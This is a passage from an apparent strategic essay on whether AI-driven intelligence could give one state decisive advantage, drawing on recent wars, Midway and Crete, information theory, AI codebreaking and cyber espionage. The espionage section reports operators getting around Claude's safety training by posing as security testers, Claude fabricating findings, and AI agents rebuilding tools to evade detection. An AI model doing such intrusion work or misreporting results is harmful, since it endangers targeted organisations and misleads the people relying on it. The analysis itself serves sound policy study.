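Israel had inside knowledge of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Its intelligence services had spent much of the period after Israel's inconclusive 2006 war with Hezbollah preparing for the next one, though the same services failed to stop Hamas on October 7, 2023. When Hezbollah's leaders feared that Israel was tracking their members' mobile phones, they handed out pagers instead. Israel had secretly arranged to supply the pagers, with explosives inside. It detonated thousands of them on September 17, 2024, and walkie-talkies the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000.

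Israel then used what it knew about people and places to choose targets. It killed the commanders of Hezbollah's elite force at a meeting in Beirut and bombed rocket stores across Lebanon, many of them in or near homes. On September 27 it killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the movement for 32 years, in his underground headquarters. Analysts had expected Hezbollah to fire thousands of rockets a day in an all-out war, but it never came close to that rate.

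The political gains were substantial at first. Hezbollah had promised to keep firing until Israel stopped fighting in Gaza, but in November 2024 it accepted a ceasefire without that condition. In August 2025 the Lebanese government told its army to draw up a plan to disarm Hezbollah.

But Hezbollah refused to give up its weapons and found new commanders. In March 2026 it opened fire on Israel again, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, its main sponsor. By June Lebanon had another shaky ceasefire, and many people who had fled could not go home. Israel had known enough in 2024 to cripple Hezbollah within two weeks, but not enough to prevent another war 15 months after that year's ceasefire.

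### Iran since June 2025

Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 is the closest recent case to one-sided transparency between states. When Israel attacked on June 13, it knew where senior commanders and nuclear scientists lived and where the leaders of the missile force were meeting. It killed the chief of the armed forces and the head of the Revolutionary Guards in the first hours. Agents inside Iran used drones they had smuggled in to destroy air defences and missile launchers. Israeli aircraft were soon flying over Tehran, and Israel lost no pilots. On June 22 American bombers hit the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and other nuclear sites. A ceasefire followed two days later.

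The attackers knew much more about Iran's nuclear buildings than about the material that had been moved out of them. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the bombing, inspectors could no longer verify where it was. Uranium in sealed containers is much easier to move and hide than an enrichment plant, and the war had ended most of the inspections that tracked it.

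On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a new and much larger campaign, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The American bombing lasted 38 days, as long as the bombing of Iraq in 1991, but this time no ground army followed. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and the government did not fall. Iran responded with missiles and drones and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Gulf.

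The attackers' control of the air did not prevent this. Zagorodnyuk argues that the air now has separate layers, so an air force can control high altitudes and still fail to stop cheap drones flying low. The Kyiv Independent reports that Iranian Shahed drones did more than a billion dollars of damage to American facilities in the Gulf, and that the war raised oil prices, which helped Russia earn more from its exports. In June 2026 the US Senate joined the House in voting to halt the war.

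Iran's military losses were severe and its nuclear programme may take years to rebuild, which are real gains for the United States and Israel. They were also able to find and kill Iran's top leader, but they could not control what the state did next. Killing a country's leaders doesn't give the attacker control over their successors, and a government under bombardment may see giving in as more dangerous than holding out.

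### Midway and Crete

Two battles of the Second World War help isolate the value of knowledge, because codebreakers revealed the attack in advance in both.

In May 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of the Japanese navy's main code. They knew that Japan was about to attack a place it called "AF", and suspected that this was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. To check, they had Midway report by uncoded radio that its desalination plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon said that AF was short of water.

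Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had three aircraft carriers against the four Japan was sending, and far fewer ships overall. He placed his carriers northeast of Midway, where the Japanese did not expect them. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, predicted where and when the Japanese carriers would appear, and Nimitz later told him the prediction was off by five miles, five degrees and five minutes.

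The battle could still have gone the other way. On June 4 the torpedo bombers from the American carriers scored no hits, and Japanese fighters shot down nearly all of them. One group of dive bombers found nothing where it expected the enemy, and found the carriers only because its leader followed a lone Japanese destroyer. American dive bombers fatally damaged all four Japanese carriers that day, and the Americans lost one carrier in the battle. Japan never regained the initiative, but it fought on for three more years. Since American shipyards were about to launch far more carriers than Japan could, Midway probably hastened a victory that was already likely.

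The defenders of Crete had equally good information in May 1941. British codebreakers had read German air force messages and learned that paratroopers would land at Maleme, Rethymno and Heraklion, and roughly when. General Bernard Freyberg had about 40,000 British, Australian, New Zealand and Greek troops against some 22,000 Germans. His men were waiting when the paratroopers landed on May 20, and they killed many of them.

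He lost the island because he could not hold Maleme airfield. The battalion defending it had few working radios, and on the first night its commander withdrew from the hill above the runway because he believed his forward companies were gone. The Germans began landing fresh troops there the next day. Freyberg had kept some of his forces back to guard the coast, and the historian Antony Beevor argues that he had misread one of the decoded messages and expected a much larger landing by sea. Others reply that the need to protect the codebreaking secret limited how he could use the messages. Even a perfect reading would not have given him air cover, because the last British fighters had left the day before the attack. German aircraft could therefore attack almost any unit that moved in daylight. The survivors began leaving the island eight days after the battle started.

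Nimitz and Freyberg differed more in their ability to use what they knew than in what they knew. Nimitz could secretly move his carriers to the right place and reach the enemy from there. Freyberg had soldiers near the right place, but he had no aircraft and too few radios to learn that he was losing the airfield. A state with an AI lead would be in Freyberg's position wherever its forces were too distant or too weak to act on what its analysts had found.

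The value of perfect information also depends on the target. Japan could not replace four carriers and their veteran mechanics in time, whereas Hezbollah and Iran replaced dead commanders within weeks or months. An attacker gains most when the targets are few, essential and slow to rebuild. Nuclear forces fit that description better than almost anything else a state owns, which is the best argument for premise 5.

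The war's aim then determines whether a military success lasts. Soldiers could take Kuwait from Iraq by force, but Hezbollah had to agree to disarm, and Iran's leaders had to agree to change their policies. Knowing where people are helps an attacker kill them, but it helps much less in making the survivors comply. A decisive strategic advantage would require every rival to comply at once, and no side in these wars got even one to comply without an occupation or a surrender.

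Iraq, Hezbollah and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Russia has them, and it did not use them when Ukrainian drones hit an oil refinery in Moscow in May 2026. But Ukraine was not trying to disarm Russia or overthrow its government. A government that believed its rival could see all its missiles and was about to destroy them would have far more reason to use them.

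## What analysis can and cannot infer about hidden capabilities

Most military AI in use today helps people get through evidence faster. A superhuman analyst might be more valuable because it could deduce things that no human team would notice. That would greatly strengthen premise 2 of the transparency argument, that AI turns evidence into correct judgements, and the leader could then manage with fewer satellites and spies. But there are limits to what any analyst, however clever, can learn from evidence.

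### How much the evidence contains

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose a rival has a secret missile factory at one of 1,024 equally likely sites. Ten yes-or-no questions, answered truthfully and each halving the list, would locate the factory, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is 10 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which the evidence reduces that uncertainty. Evidence that always narrowed the list to 64 sites would carry 4 bits, because six of the ten questions would remain.

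Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain two theorems that apply here. According to the data processing inequality, a conclusion cannot contain more information about the hidden fact than the evidence behind it. An analyst can sharpen the picture, translate the intercept or think for a thousand years, and there will still be only 4 bits. (Anything relevant that the analyst already knew counts as part of the evidence.)

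Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate for an analyst with incomplete evidence. With M equally likely possibilities and I bits of evidence, the chance of naming the wrong one is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M. For the factory, with 1,024 possible sites and 4 bits of evidence, this is 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 0.5, so any analyst, human or machine, will name the wrong site at least half the time.

The same 4 bits can be much more useful to one attacker than to another. An informant who names the right site half the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, supplies almost exactly 4 bits. Following his tips gives the minimum error rate of 50%. Evidence that narrows the list to 64 sites also carries 4 bits, but a single guess from that list would be wrong 98% of the time. A general with 64 missiles would still prefer the list, because he could destroy the factory for certain by hitting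 every site on it. With the informant's tip, he could hit the named site and 63 others and still miss the factory 47% of the time.

Superintelligence would not remove these limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The report discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable worlds, but even this agent starts out ignorant and has to learn from what it observes.

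### What human analysts leave unused

People usually infer far less than the available evidence allows, which leaves a lot of room for AI to do better. About 23 error-free yes-or-no answers, or 23 bits of information, could identify one square kilometre in a country the size of China. A single satellite photograph contains millions of bits, though nearly all of them describe irrelevant details such as trees and roofs.

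Weak clues can also add up. A clue that answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question correctly 63% of the time carries only about 0.05 bits of information, and a busy analyst would ignore it. By Fano's inequality, reducing the error rate for the factory to 5% takes at least 8.5 bits, or at least 170 such clues if their errors are independent. An AI could collect and weigh that many clues about each of a thousand questions, which no human team would do.

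Old ciphers show how much people can overlook. Carter Church, an engineer at an American security company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one picture of an encrypted letter from 1809, and six hours later he had the text, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. Napoleon's stepson had written the letter to tell one of the emperor's marshals where French and allied troops were. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church thinks AI mostly brings persistence.

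*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes an even simpler oversight. Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, ended a 1653 book with two lines of 32 numbers that nobody had managed to read, although the key was in the same book, in a series of 32 appeals. Anthropic's model worked out in 44 minutes that each number points to a word in the matching appeal, and that the first letters of those words spell a prayer for Charles II.

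The model then solved a longer Urquhart cipher, except for nine letters that came out as nonsense. Either Urquhart or the printer made a mistake, and the model could not recover the letters from the numbers it had. Jaff had also told it to avoid the hardest ciphers and let it choose one that looked solvable, a choice an intelligence agency seldom has.

### Messages with and without an answer in them

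In all of these cases, the ciphertext, together with books or records that people already had, contained the answer. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much ciphertext this takes. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always in the same way. The key holds about 88 bits of uncertainty, and the regularities of English reduce it by about 3.2 bits per letter of ciphertext. After roughly 28 letters, only one key is likely to produce sensible English. Church could trust his result because a wrong key would have had essentially no chance of producing a coherent letter.

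A short encrypted message may have several sensible solutions. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), a post on Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana, describes an encrypted paragraph from 1574 that may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding a second letter from the same French ambassador, which had the decoded text in its margin.

The one-time pad is the extreme case. The sender and receiver share a list of random numbers as long as the message. The sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by the next number on the list, and neither side uses the list again. An eavesdropper who tries every possible list on a six-letter message will find one that gives ATTACK, another that gives RETIRE, and one for every other string of six letters, but nothing in the ciphertext favors any of them. The ciphertext carries no information about the message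 except its length, so by the data processing inequality even a superintelligence would learn nothing more from it.

The one-time pad protects a message only if people follow the rules. In the 1940s the Soviet Union issued some pages twice, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. Distributing enough random numbers is also laborious, so most modern communications use a short key many times. A long message encrypted this way usually contains enough information to determine the original text, and is protected only by the enormous amount of computation needed to recover it. A mathematical shortcut would remove that protection. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a paper on AI codebreaking, explains that one successful attack on an encryption scheme undermines every system built on it and may expose old messages too. Pruet and colleagues note that adversaries can store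 encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. They worry that AI's progress in mathematics could threaten even the newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

A correct decryption is easy to recognise because it makes sense, but an estimate of a rival's hidden weapons can make sense and still be wrong. An AI may therefore be much better at producing explanations than at identifying the true one.

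### Secrets about people and secrets about nature

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets from technological ones, and the two kinds leave different evidence. A social secret, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, leaves traces in what people do, and these traces are more informative when people act out of habit. Anne Neuberger, a former White House technology official, told the researchers that AI could help enemies find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations."

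How much an AI could reconstruct depends on the question. Whether the cabinet approved a plan may be a single bit of information, which troop movements or cancelled holidays could reveal. The exact words of a two-hour meeting contain something like 100,000 bits, almost none of which would affect anything visible from outside. An AI might therefore learn that ministers had approved an attack but not which minister had objected or why, and it could not discover a decision they had not yet made.

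A technological secret is different because others can discover the same facts about nature independently. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret data to design an atomic bomb, and it judged the result credible. AI could make such rediscovery far more common. Rediscovery should be quickest for algorithms, which need only computers. Weapons may need physical tests, and *From AGI to ASI* says that experiments will still take real time if they cannot be simulated precisely enough.

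But rediscovery shows what a rival could build, and the rival may have built something else or nothing. In 1960 the United States was making intercontinental missiles and knew how they worked, yet American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ready to fire by mid-1961. The real number was about four. Satellite photographs, rather than better physics, brought the estimate down.

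Knowing how something works can still make it easier to find. If a missile factory needs a rail line and a large power supply, and only 32 of the 1,024 sites have both, the uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 5 before anyone looks at a photograph. Another 4 bits of evidence could leave two sites.

### Geist's case against lifting the fog

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist makes two separate arguments against premise 2. In a review of the same title, Karadeniz (2025) traces both the technology's limits and the impossibility of total awareness to the problem of reasoning under uncertainty.

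Geist's first argument, as Lin summarises it, is that analysts need a theory of which data to ignore, because some of it may be unreliable. A report of troop movements may be enemy disinformation, for example, or a sensor may be faulty. The theory has to come from outside the data, because any extra data used to test it would be open to the same doubts.

An informant who answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits per answer. A liar who is wrong 90% of the time supplies just as much, as long as the analyst knows he is a liar and reverses his answers. If the analyst thinks the informant is equally likely to be honest or lying, the informant's answers about whether a tunnel is occupied carry no information, and asking him a thousand times doesn't help. But inspecting one other tunnel he has described would give strong evidence of which he is, and his old answers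 would become useful. So Geist is right that data cannot establish its own reliability, but a little outside knowledge can sometimes make much of it usable.

Second, Geist argues that the computation may be impossible in practice. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same data. More data rules some out but also gives the computer more to reconcile, and the work can grow faster than computing power. Suppose analysts are watching 100 vehicles, each either a launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Ten more vehicles would raise this to about 40 million years. America's sevenfold lead over China in AI computing would let it analyze fewer than three more vehicles than China could in the same time.

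An analyst who can judge each vehicle separately needs only 100 judgements and has no reason to search that way. The problem becomes hard when the evidence makes those judgements depend on each other, for example when many intercepts each reveal how many launchers are in one of several overlapping groups, but not which vehicles they are.

Lin admires the book but gives two reasons the task may not be hopeless. First, Geist's result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and most real ones may be much easier. A designer who understands the problem well might be able to show that commanders will never face the worst case. Second, an approximate answer often takes far less computing than the best one. Some methods come with a guarantee, for instance that the result will be at least half as good as the best possible.

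That guarantee would be useful in a conventional war, but in a disarming strike, a plan guaranteed to be half as good as the best possible plan might leave 50 launchers where the best plan would destroy all 100. Approximate methods often do much better than their guarantees, as *From AGI to ASI* notes, but *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find good approximate solutions to some kinds of problem. Neither work shows whether hunting launchers is one of them. Geist's second argument therefore makes perfect awareness doubtful but gives little indication of how good an imperfect picture could be. His first argument seems stronger, because faster computers don't make a source honest.

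### When the rival chooses the evidence

A rival that can shape the evidence tightens most of these limits. If better concealment cuts the evidence about the factory from 4 bits to 1, the minimum error rises from 50% to 80%. Fano's inequality still holds, but an analyst who doesn't know about the concealment will be far too confident. The rival could also choose a site at random from all 1,024, including those without a rail line. The factory would cost more to run, but an analyst who had ruled out the unsuitable sites would almost certainly have excluded the actual one.

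Adding up weak clues also becomes riskier, because 170 clues that all come from one planted story are together no stronger evidence than that story. Outside checks can also mislead, since a double agent can tell the truth for years to earn trust and then lie once when it matters. Such deception makes Geist's first problem considerably worse, and forces in the field already exploit that problem with decoys and fake radio calls.

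Lin's first reply is also weaker because a rival has a strong incentive to create the worst case. Cryptographers do this routinely, using ciphers that take little computation to apply but make a message extremely hard to read. Nobody has shown how to do the same with trucks, which need fuel and roads, though the proposed fog-of-war machines would be an attempt. Lin warns that the guarantees of approximate methods also depend on assumptions about the problem, and a rival that discovered those assumptions could deliberately violate them.

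The leader has one advantage in return, because the rival must choose what evidence to leave without knowing how good the analyst will be. Whoever encrypted the 1809 letter was trying to defeat the codebreakers of the time. States have already left decades of photographs, purchase records and radio signals in other states' archives, and they cannot change them now. Better analysis of those archives most threatens secrets that change slowly, such as tunnels, factories and weapon designs, some of which the United States intends to protect indefinitely. It would reveal much less about where a launcher crew drove this morning, especially if the crew chose its route at random. To learn that, the leader would need fresh evidence, perhaps from breaking into the network that carries the crew's orders.

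## Reading plans and secrets through AI-driven cyber espionage

A state that cannot work out where a missile launcher has gone can try to steal the crew's orders. Theft supplies evidence that inference cannot replace. With too little evidence, even a superintelligence can only guess where a secret missile factory is, but a genuine copy of the construction contract would give the address to anyone who read it. The state still has to get into the rival's network, avoid detection and decide whether the file is genuine.

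### Where AI helps the thief

Cyber espionage is laborious. Someone has to find a flaw in the target's software or settings, move from computer to computer until they find something worth copying, and then read what they copied. AI can search for flaws that few specialists have time to look for, run many intrusions at once, and translate, summarise and rank the stolen files. Processing the files may matter most to an intelligence agency, because a ministry's mail server can hold millions of messages in a language that few of the agency's analysts read well.

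Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a detailed public account of one such campaign. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators got around the model's safety training by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available tools, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting it by intelligence value, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the result. Even at 20 minutes of review for every two hours of work, one operator could keep six such jobs going.

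The results were less impressive than the method. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, offering passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a critical discovery. An operator can check a password by trying it, but can check a summary of a cabinet paper only by reading the paper, which takes the time the AI was supposed to save.

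The operators had also rented their AI from Anthropic, an American company that could see their requests. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity and closed their accounts. An agency that ran its own model, or a downloaded one, would not have exposed itself in this way.

### Espionage cases from 2026

Later campaigns were more successful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time by identifying an intruder's tools, because replacing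 them took skilled work.

A separate Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. In a single month, the group used automated research to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in one class of network equipment. Neither group used Anthropic's most capable models.

The case that matters most to the transparency argument came to light in December. American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing routinely denies such allegations, and officials have not said publicly what the hackers took. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations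 to contain such attacks automatically, presumably because a person would react too slowly. If the officials are right, the country with the best AI has failed to keep a rival with weaker AI out of its intelligence agencies. That is strong evidence against premise 3, which requires the leader to see its rivals' secrets while keeping its own hidden.

### How good the models are at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute measures a model's hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, then exceeded this trend.

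The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. By May, Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

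These tests probably overstate what the models could do against a defence ministry. The testers had switched off the safeguards that public users face, though a government with its own copy could do that too. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Avoiding detection also matters much more in espionage than in a test, and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that tools of this kind sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

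Epoch AI found in October that models anyone can download trail the best models in hacking by only six to seven months. The AI Security Institute's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a model six to seven months behind can manage a job of about four hours when the best model can manage one of ten. That is a real handicap against a well-defended network, where an intrusion takes many steps, but it would matter little against a poorly defended one.

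### Whether defenders can repair flaws first

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software before anyone attacks it. About 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws by May 2026, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. But each machine remains exposed to a known flaw until someone has written a repair, tested it and installed it there.

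Publishing a security fix can help attackers for a while, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and it built working attacks from eight of them. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that gave full control of the machine. GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that built cheap attacks on Firefox, also worked from fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Military systems may be especially exposed, because their owners often test updates for a long time before installing them.

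*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible remedy, a "self-healing network" whose owner uses AI agents to find and fix software flaws without waiting for the vendor. That would narrow the gap, though a bad automatic fix could disable the system.

A leading state also has to choose between protecting its own systems and spying on its rival's when both use the same software. If the United States gets Microsoft to fix a flaw in Windows to protect its own agencies, every foreign ministry that installs the update becomes safer too. If it keeps the flaw secret so that its spies can use it, its own agencies stay exposed, and a rival's AI may find the same flaw a few months later.

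### Isolated networks, couriers and planted files

A government can keep its most important files on computers with no connection to the internet. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months and advised organisations to isolate systems that do not need outside connections (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). Isolated computers can still be attacked. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached isolated computers at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably on a USB drive, and damaged centrifuges there. Spying on isolated computers is harder than sabotaging them, because the program must also get stolen files out repeatedly.

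Hackers cannot reach a document that exists only on paper, although somebody can still photograph it. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked American surveillance secrets, the Russian agency that guards the Kremlin ordered electric typewriters. Sending messages on paper requires couriers, who are slow and can be followed. Osama bin Laden lived without a telephone or internet connection for years, and the CIA found him through the man who carried his messages. If a nuclear force relied on couriers, an order to retaliate could also arrive too late.

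Planting false files is a cheaper defense. During the 2017 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign created false accounts filled with fake documents, so that hackers would have to spend time checking what they had stolen. AI can now write such documents by the thousand. Suppose a ministry stores nine false versions of a war plan beside the real one. A thief who takes all ten and cannot tell them apart still has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which is real. But the ministry's own officers must know which version is real, so the thief can look for that information instead. A false file can also serve as an alarm, since no legitimate user has a reason to open it.

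A rival that discovers an intrusion can cut off the spy's access, change its own plans, or leave the intruder in place and feed it lies. Running many intrusions at once makes discovery more likely. If a state has 50 running and the rival has an independent 2% chance of noticing each one in a given month, the chance that it notices at least one that month is about 64%. If all 50 use similar tools, finding one may lead investigators to the rest.

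### What encryption still protects

Encryption protects messages in transit and files while they are locked, but the recipient has to decrypt a message to read it, and an intruder on the recipient's device can then read it too. The Russian-linked group collected WhatsApp conversations by taking over accounts, without breaking WhatsApp's encryption.

Someone who only intercepts the encrypted traffic has a much harder task. In most secure connections, the two computers use a public-key method to agree on a secret key over an open line, then scramble the message with a faster cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The version of AES with the shortest keys has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to go through them all.

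In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had found at a cost of roughly $100,000 each. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still impossible in practice because the victim would have to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

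The other attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature meant to resist quantum computers. For the smallest version, it cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack exposed no secrets, because HAWK was not in use and a signature proves who sent a message rather than hiding its contents. But it showed that AI can find mathematical flaws that specialists have overlooked, since the model took about 60 hours to find a weakness that experts had missed in two years of review.

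Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that American agencies issued a more serious warning on December 2. The agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. They gave no details, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Despite the headline of *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, Tangermann (2026) acknowledges that no company has publicly announced a way to break RSA, a widely used public-key method.

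Better encryption cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later. If they recorded the exchange that set up the secret key, a future break of the public-key method would give them that key, and they could read the whole conversation without attacking AES. Suppose a ministry takes three years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for ten years, and the break comes in year eight. A message sent today would be exposed two years too early, and one sent just before the changeover would be exposed about five years too early.

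A state that first found a way to break its rivals' encryption, and kept it secret, could read years of messages it had already intercepted, without hacking into their computers and risking discovery there. This is probably the largest intelligence gain that a short AI lead could bring. Old messages could reveal agents, negotiating habits and weapon designs.

### How long the access would last

Even before today's AI, hackers could keep access to networks for months. In 2020 Russian intelligence used a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds to enter nine US federal agencies, and a security company noticed only about nine months later.

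Suppose a state with an AI lead has five independent ways into a rival's network, and each month the rival has a 20% chance of closing each one that remains open. The chance that at least one still works is 78% after six months, 30% after a year and 2% after two years. If the leader also finds one new way in every month, it will keep an average of five open indefinitely. Lasting access therefore depends on finding new ways in as fast as the rival closes the old ones.

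A lead of six or seven months might sustain that pace against ordinary ministries and defence companies, which run a lot of old software. It seems much less likely to do so against a small, isolated network that carries nuclear orders, where the rival can replace everything and allow almost no outside contact. A rival could also steal the models that provide the lead. Security reviews by RAND reportedly found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers, though Anthropic says RAND had no access to its systems.

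The leader would most likely gain a burst of access early in its lead, then have to compete with defenders for access, succeeding on some networks and failing on others. Any slow-changing secrets it copied early on would stay useful after it lost access.

### Plans that nobody wrote down

A spy with complete access to a government's files can still misjudge its intentions. Armed forces write plans for wars they never expect to fight. In 1930 the United States approved War Plan Red, for a war against the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. The plan would have been a poor guide to American policy for a spy who stole it.

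Leaders can also keep their real plans out of the files. In October 1956, British, French and Israeli negotiators secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, giving Britain and France a pretext to seize the Suez Canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had not wanted a written record. When he learned that one existed, he sent officials back to Paris to have every copy destroyed. Britain burned its copy, but Israel kept one. A spy with full access to the Foreign Office's files would have missed the agreement, but might have found it in Israeli files.

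The thief would still have seen a good deal in London, because an invasion needs ships, fuel and orders to thousands of people. Leaders can leave a decision unwritten, but they cannot carry it out without telling subordinates, who write things down. Files are therefore better evidence of what a state is ready to do than of whether it will do it. A hacked phone might record a conversation that nobody wrote down, unless the ministers had left their phones outside the room.

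## Why states with superior collection were still surprised

Intelligence helps a government only if the government believes it in time. Premise 4 of the transparency argument is that the leading state's government would believe its AI's reports and act on them. The United States in 1941 and Israel in 1973 and 2023 had excellent sources on enemies who were about to attack, but were still unprepared when the attacks came.

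### Pearl Harbor in 1941

By late 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and Washington could usually predict what Japanese diplomats would do next, as Wohlstetter (1962) recounts in *Pearl Harbor*. In October the codebreakers decrypted a message from Tokyo asking its Honolulu consulate to report which warships were in each part of the harbour.

Washington concluded that war was near but would begin in South-East Asia. On November 27 the navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets and did not mention Hawaii. Few of the decrypted messages reached the commanders in Hawaii, because Washington wanted to keep its codebreaking secret. On December 7 two radar operators saw the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. An officer told them not to worry, because he was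 expecting American bombers from California.

Wohlstetter argued that analysts could not pick out the signals of the Pearl Harbor attack from the noise of irrelevant and conflicting reports. Other evidence pointed to an attack on Siberia or the Panama Canal, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. No attack had followed earlier alerts, and American planners doubted that Japan would start a war it could not win.

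The historian David Kahn objected that there was hardly any signal to find. Japan's navy had not told its diplomats about the plan, and the Americans could not yet read enough of the navy's code. No intercept mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If Kahn is right, the case counts more against premise 1 than against premise 4, although the harbour request and the radar sighting were real clues. *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)* cites a different objection from a book on the CIA's failures, that an agency's culture shapes what its analysts regard as a signal. A National Park Service paper mentions some writers' claim that President Roosevelt deliberately left the fleet exposed, but calls Wohlstetter's account probably the most authoritative and balanced.

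### Israel in 1973

Before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973, Israel had a spy at the top of the Egyptian government. The spy, Ashraf Marwan, was the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and a close adviser to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Israel also had listening devices, called the "special means", on phone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. They could reportedly pick up conversations in the rooms where the phones stood, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), which draws on the work of the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph.

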